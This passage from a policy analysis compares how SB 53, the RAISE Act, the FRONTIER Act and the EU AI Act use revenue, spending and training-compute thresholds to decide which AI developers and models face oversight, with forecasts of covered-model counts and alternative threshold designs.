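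The tests can produce very different results. In the table below, each company's figures have stayed the same for three years, except that the retailer began its AI work this year.

| Company | Large under SB 53 | Covered by Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Covered by ARI's blueprint | Large under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with a frontier model, no revenue and $2 billion a year in AI spending | No | Yes | Yes | No |
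| Retailer with $50 billion in revenue that spends $150 million training one frontier model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Laboratory with a frontier model, $300 million a year in revenue and $600 million a year in AI spending | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory with $1 billion a year in revenue, $2 billion a year in AI spending and no model above 8 × 10^25 operations | No | Yes | No | No |
| Small laboratory with a dangerous model that took 2 × 10^24 operations | No | No | No | No |

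The table assumes that the first and third companies each spend at least $100 million of their annual AI budgets on training. The first row shows a gap in the FRONTIER Act. A laboratory that sells nothing stays in the lowest tier however much it spends, because its revenue never reaches $50 million. Such a laboratory might use its best models only internally.

The problem in the last row would be hard to fix under the bill. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, considering advances in the efficiency of algorithms and chips, but could only raise them. If those advances made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them. Arnold and Bernardo had warned that a threshold can become too narrow as well as too broad, but the regulator could correct only a threshold that is too broad.

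The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to Saxena, Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing and thought the House might vote in December on a package combining the bill with other AI bills. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that it was still unclear what form the new Congress's work on AI would take. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

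## Does training compute show which models need oversight?

A model-level trigger assumes that a model's danger does not depend on who owns it, so in principle it can cover a small laboratory that a test of company size would miss. But nobody can observe a model's dangers before it exists, so the EU and the American states use training compute as a stand-in for them.

The case for compute is that models trained with more of it are generally more capable, that developers can estimate the amount before training ends, and that outsiders can at least partly check it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research service, adds that compute costs money, so a threshold concentrates regulation on the companies with the most resources.

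The European Commission's reasons for using a 10^23 compute test to identify general-purpose models are mostly practical. Its guidelines explain that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, so a single threshold can replace two, and that providers can estimate compute fairly easily. The same passage calls compute an imperfect proxy. For the 10^25 threshold, which the Act itself sets, the guidelines only cite a recital that treats compute as a relevant metric for identifying high-impact capabilities.

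### How far the danger belongs to the model

The claim that danger comes from the model itself is most convincing when a company has published the weights, because anyone can then run them. It is less convincing when the model stays on its developer's servers, because the tools, safeguards and run-time compute used with the same weights can make it much more or less dangerous.

Erben and colleagues also point out that a capability can become less worrying as society adapts to it. For example, a model that finds a common type of software flaw is a serious threat while most companies are exposed, but a much smaller one after they have used similar models to repair their systems. A law with model-level triggers therefore still has to provide for reassessing each model.

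### Where the link between compute and capability weakens

The best evidence linking compute to capability comes from pre-training. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next token. Post-training weakens this relationship. Compute still helps predict average results across many tasks, but it does not reliably predict results on any single one. That is a problem for laws that focus mainly on a few specific abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks.

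Reinforcement learning can greatly improve one skill with a modest amount of compute. Distillation can pass a large model's abilities to a small one. Reasoning at run time can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute.

OpenAI's o1-mini was an early example of a smaller model outperforming a larger one on a demanding task. OpenAI released it in September 2024 as a smaller, cheaper relative of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1-mini scored 70% on a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, while the larger o1-preview scored about 45%. o1-mini was weak on general knowledge, which fits the view that compute predicts a model's breadth better than it predicts any one skill. OpenAI did not publish the training compute of either model, so the example does not show that o1-mini was below any legal threshold.

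DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is a clearer case because DeepSeek published the figures for its base model, V3. V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of R1's compute went to post-training, which would bring the total to about 4.1 × 10^24. That is less than half the EU threshold and about 4% of the American one, yet DeepSeek reported results close to o1's in mathematics and programming. The California committee named R1 as an example of a frontier model, but its own bill apparently would not have covered R1.

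Outsiders usually can't do this calculation for the newest models. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If so, either developers have completed larger runs without disclosing enough to measure them, or their recent gains have come from something other than larger runs, and there isn't enough public data to tell which.

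Better algorithms weaken a fixed compute threshold by reducing the compute needed to produce a given ability. If a dangerous ability takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to produce in 2026, and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year, the same ability would take 4 × 10^25 operations in 2027.

| Year | Compute needed for the same ability | Above the American threshold? | Above the EU threshold? |
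|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 2027 | 4 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2028 | 1.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2029 | 4.4 × 10^24 | No | No |

Training compute can remain a good guide to which models lead the field even as it becomes a poor guide to which models have a particular dangerous ability. The largest developers can also use efficiency improvements, and so far they have tended to use the savings to train larger models. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

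### Estimating and checking the figure

Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know one to three weeks before a model's final pre-training run that the model will cross the threshold. They concede that a regulator learns little about the model's risks before it is trained. Advance estimates are also less useful if the developer keeps training the model for years, because there is no single run to plan for.

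Outsiders can check a declared compute total by comparing two estimates. If a model's size and training data imply 8 × 10^24 operations, but the chips its developer rented could have performed 2.1 × 10^25, the Commission would have good reason to ask how the developer used the remaining capacity. There may be an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments or serving paying customers.

Undeclared training runs are harder to find. Cloud companies could report customers who rent very large amounts of compute, regulators could keep a list of large data centres, and employees could report violations. A model that performs unusually well for its declared compute might also prompt an investigation, although efficient training could produce the same result. Erben and colleagues doubt that comprehensive checks are feasible without new laws or international agreements, and say it is unclear whether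 the AI Act gives anyone the right to demand data from cloud companies.

### What to include in the total

Even an honest developer needs to know which compute counts. The European Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. A provider that builds a model by merging existing sets of weights must include the compute used to train them. Providers can leave out compute used for safety tests, research that only informed their staff, failed experiments in generating data, and auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

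In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting much more compute, including compute used for teacher models, abandoned versions and data preparation. They would exempt free resources that other people have published, and work done only to reduce risks to society. They are concerned that developers will move compute into whatever activities the rules leave out.

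The choice can determine whether a model qualifies. For example, a company might train a teacher model, then do a large pre-training run for a new, smaller model and improve it with text the teacher generates.

| Use of compute | Operations | Updates to the final weights only | Commission's guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 7 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
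| Fine-tuning | 1 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private text, most of it discarded | 3 × 10^24 | Not counted | Counted | Counted |
| Earlier pre-training run that failed | 4 × 10^24 | Not counted | Probably not counted | Counted |
| Training the teacher | 3 × 10^25 | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |
| **Total** | | **8 × 10^24** | **1.1 × 10^25** | **4.5 × 10^25** |

The same model is below the EU threshold on the narrowest count, just above it on the Commission's, and at more than four times the threshold on the broadest. It's unclear whether the failed run counts, because the guidelines don't mention failed runs. But they exclude compute that helped only through lessons people learned from it, and this exclusion probably covers a run whose weights the company deleted.

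Leaving out the teacher's compute is hard to justify if the total is supposed to predict capability, since the student gets some of its abilities from the teacher. But if the teacher's compute counted in full, a company that used one teacher to produce fifty students would have fifty models above the threshold, even if some were small enough to run on a phone.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the loophole with DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of less than $6 million left out the R1 teacher that helped train it. However, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. If the teacher was also built on V3, adding its full cost would count V3's pre-training twice.

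Their remedy for free resources is more persuasive. They suggest that regulators might still count the compute behind a data set or model if the developer published it shortly before starting a project, perhaps within the previous six months. That would make it harder to avoid the EU presumption by publishing synthetic data. They also recommend separate triggers for cost and compute, because a developer can reduce its compute by paying people to write data instead of generating it with a model.

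### How many models cross the thresholds

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They start with the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They divide this training share among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took around 90% of the compute. To reflect their uncertainty, they run the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions.

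| By the end of | Models above 10^25: median (90% range) | Models above 10^26: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

These are running totals of released models, including any that developers have since withdrawn. They differ from the number of models that the AI Act covers because some of the models will never be available in the EU and others may generate only images or video. The totals also leave out models that a second company has modified.

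Kumar and Manning report that their ranges contain every actual count from 2020 to 2023. But they built the forecast from data that included those years, so later counts are a better test. They cite an Epoch AI count from April 2025 of about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. The first figure was already near the bottom of their range for the end of 2025, so that lower bound looks too low.

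Epoch AI's own forecast, from May 2025, used a different method but gave a similar result. Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. It expected more than 200 by 2030. Epoch counts later versions built from the same pre-training run as one model, much as the Commission does.

More recent evidence is indirect. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross the EU threshold in the coming months, which fits Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 32 more during the year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, AI compute could grow 4.1-fold a year only if the share of chips doing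 AI work rose by about 64% a year, which can't continue for long because the share can't exceed 100%. The forecasts for 2028 may therefore be too high, although sales of new chips are only a rough measure of the total in use.

All these counts are less certain because the leading developers are secretive. The public total may omit even one of the largest models if nobody outside the company can estimate its training compute.

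### Duties owed model by model

The growing number of models matters most for duties a company owes separately for each one. Under the EU code, a provider with ten systemic-risk models can cover them all with one framework, but it has to assess and monitor each model, and the AI Office may have ten Model Reports to read.

If the AI Office spent 15 working days a year reading reports on each model, it would need about five full-time staff for the 77 models in the median forecast for 2026, and about 21 for the 306 at the top of the 2028 range, assuming 220 working days a year. That workload is manageable. Testing the models independently would take far more time and specialist skill, and the office may run short of capable evaluators before it runs short of money.

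Some of the AI Office's work could also arrive all at once. Most of the 30 models in the April 2025 count were presumably released before that August, so providers of the ones available in the EU have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office may then have to deal with a group of ageing models while trying to understand much stronger ones.

Many of the models will also be nearly identical. Casper and colleagues suggest that legislators might prefer to regulate developers or "model families", because two versions that differ by a little fine-tuning usually behave alike. The Commission's rule on later versions already does part of this, as does the code's lighter treatment of models similar to one already assessed.

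Another response is to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 FLOP because they think the present figure covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reports that the experts who drafted the code's risk sections also called for an increase. EU governments have urged an update, but Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to one. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reports that the Commission planned to brief member states on the matter.

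Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would only delay the growth in the number of covered models by about two years. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 81 models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, about as many as will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2026. The change would also remove the presumption from models between the two figures, just as better algorithms are making models trained with that much compute more capable.

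### A threshold that follows the frontier

A law could instead cover models whose training compute is within a set factor of the largest model's. Kumar and Manning find that from 2025 to 2028, about 14 to 16 new models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest, with a 90% range of roughly 6 to 35. A regulator could plan for that number much more easily than for one that keeps growing.

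With Grok 4 as the largest known model, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 operations. If another company then trained a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26. A new model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt, although an identical one trained a few months earlier would have been covered. A moving threshold is reasonable if the law is meant to study the most advanced models, but not if it is meant to control a fixed danger. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that models with published weights trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by only six to seven months, so models behind the frontier can still be dangerous.

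A developer also can't work out whether a moving threshold covers it if the threshold depends on a rival's unpublished training run. In Kumar and Manning's illustration, the regulator solves this by setting the figure in advance for the next three months. The Commission could do that more easily than California, because providers must report their training compute to it. One exceptionally large run could still exempt everyone else, so Erben and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the general trend in frontier compute instead of the single largest model.

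This approach would suit the AI Act better than a fixed number does, because the Act's capability standard already moves with the frontier.

### A threshold based on what models can do

The most direct alternative is to define the regulated models by their capabilities. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. The more steps there are between what a law measures and the harm it is meant to prevent, the more easily the law can cover low-risk models or miss high-risk ones.

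President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used both capability and training compute to identify models that needed oversight. Its general definition covered models that performed well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control. Until officials wrote more detailed criteria, the reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold was sensible because total compute is a poor guide to a particular skill.

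California also considered a capability test. The version of SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with enough compute to be reasonably expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This test would have brought in efficient models. Later amendments replaced it with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which instead removed models that were cheap to train.

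Capability tests give clear results only after a model has been trained, so they can't easily trigger duties that begin earlier. Legislators also have to choose the tests, and a benchmark that separates strong models from weak ones today may be too easy in a year. If the law leaves the standard vague, companies can't be sure whether it applies to them.

The most serious objection, from Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that a capability trigger discourages testing, since a company that never runs a test can say it had no evidence of danger. SB 1047's wording reduced this problem because its standard was what one could reasonably expect of a model, not what its developer had found.

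A law can also separate the duty to test from the consequences of the result. It could require every developer above a low compute threshold to run specified tests, then add heavier duties for models that score well. The law would then use compute only to choose which models to test, and compute is a much better guide to that than to which models are dangerous. Developers could no longer avoid the heavier duties by not testing, but they could still test carelessly or choose conditions in which the model performs badly, so the law would need outside evaluators or clear testing standards.

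### What the American laws inherit

SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on compute even though their main duties fall on companies. Their 10^26 test therefore has most of the weaknesses of the EU's compute test, and some are worse.

The most serious problem is that neither California nor New York has another way to cover a capable model below the threshold. A company with $5 billion in revenue that had built only R1 would not be a frontier developer in either state. The European Commission could designate such a model if it were on the EU market. The American threshold is also ten times higher than the EU's, so as algorithms improve, dangerous models will fall below it sooner. In the earlier example, the compute needed to produce a given ability falls below the American threshold in 2027 and below the threshold for the EU presumption in 2029.

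The accounting rules are less developed too. If every figure in the teacher and student example were ten times larger, the company's total would be 8 × 10^25, 1.1 × 10^26 or 4.5 × 10^26 operations. The statutes don't settle whether generated text or failed runs count. For a company training its first frontier model, that uncertainty would affect more than one product, because the total decides whether the company is a frontier developer at all. (Here the teacher, at 3 × 10^26, would already have settled the question.)

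Outsiders will also find it harder to check the answer, because a transparency report doesn't have to include a model's training compute and neither state has an equivalent of the EU notification.

The American laws are better suited to a growing number of models. If the number of models above 10^26 operations rises from 24 to 81, a large frontier developer still needs only one framework, and the revenue test keeps smaller companies out of the upper tier. The developer has to publish more transparency reports, but no official has to approve them. The American triggers also give companies no reason to avoid testing.
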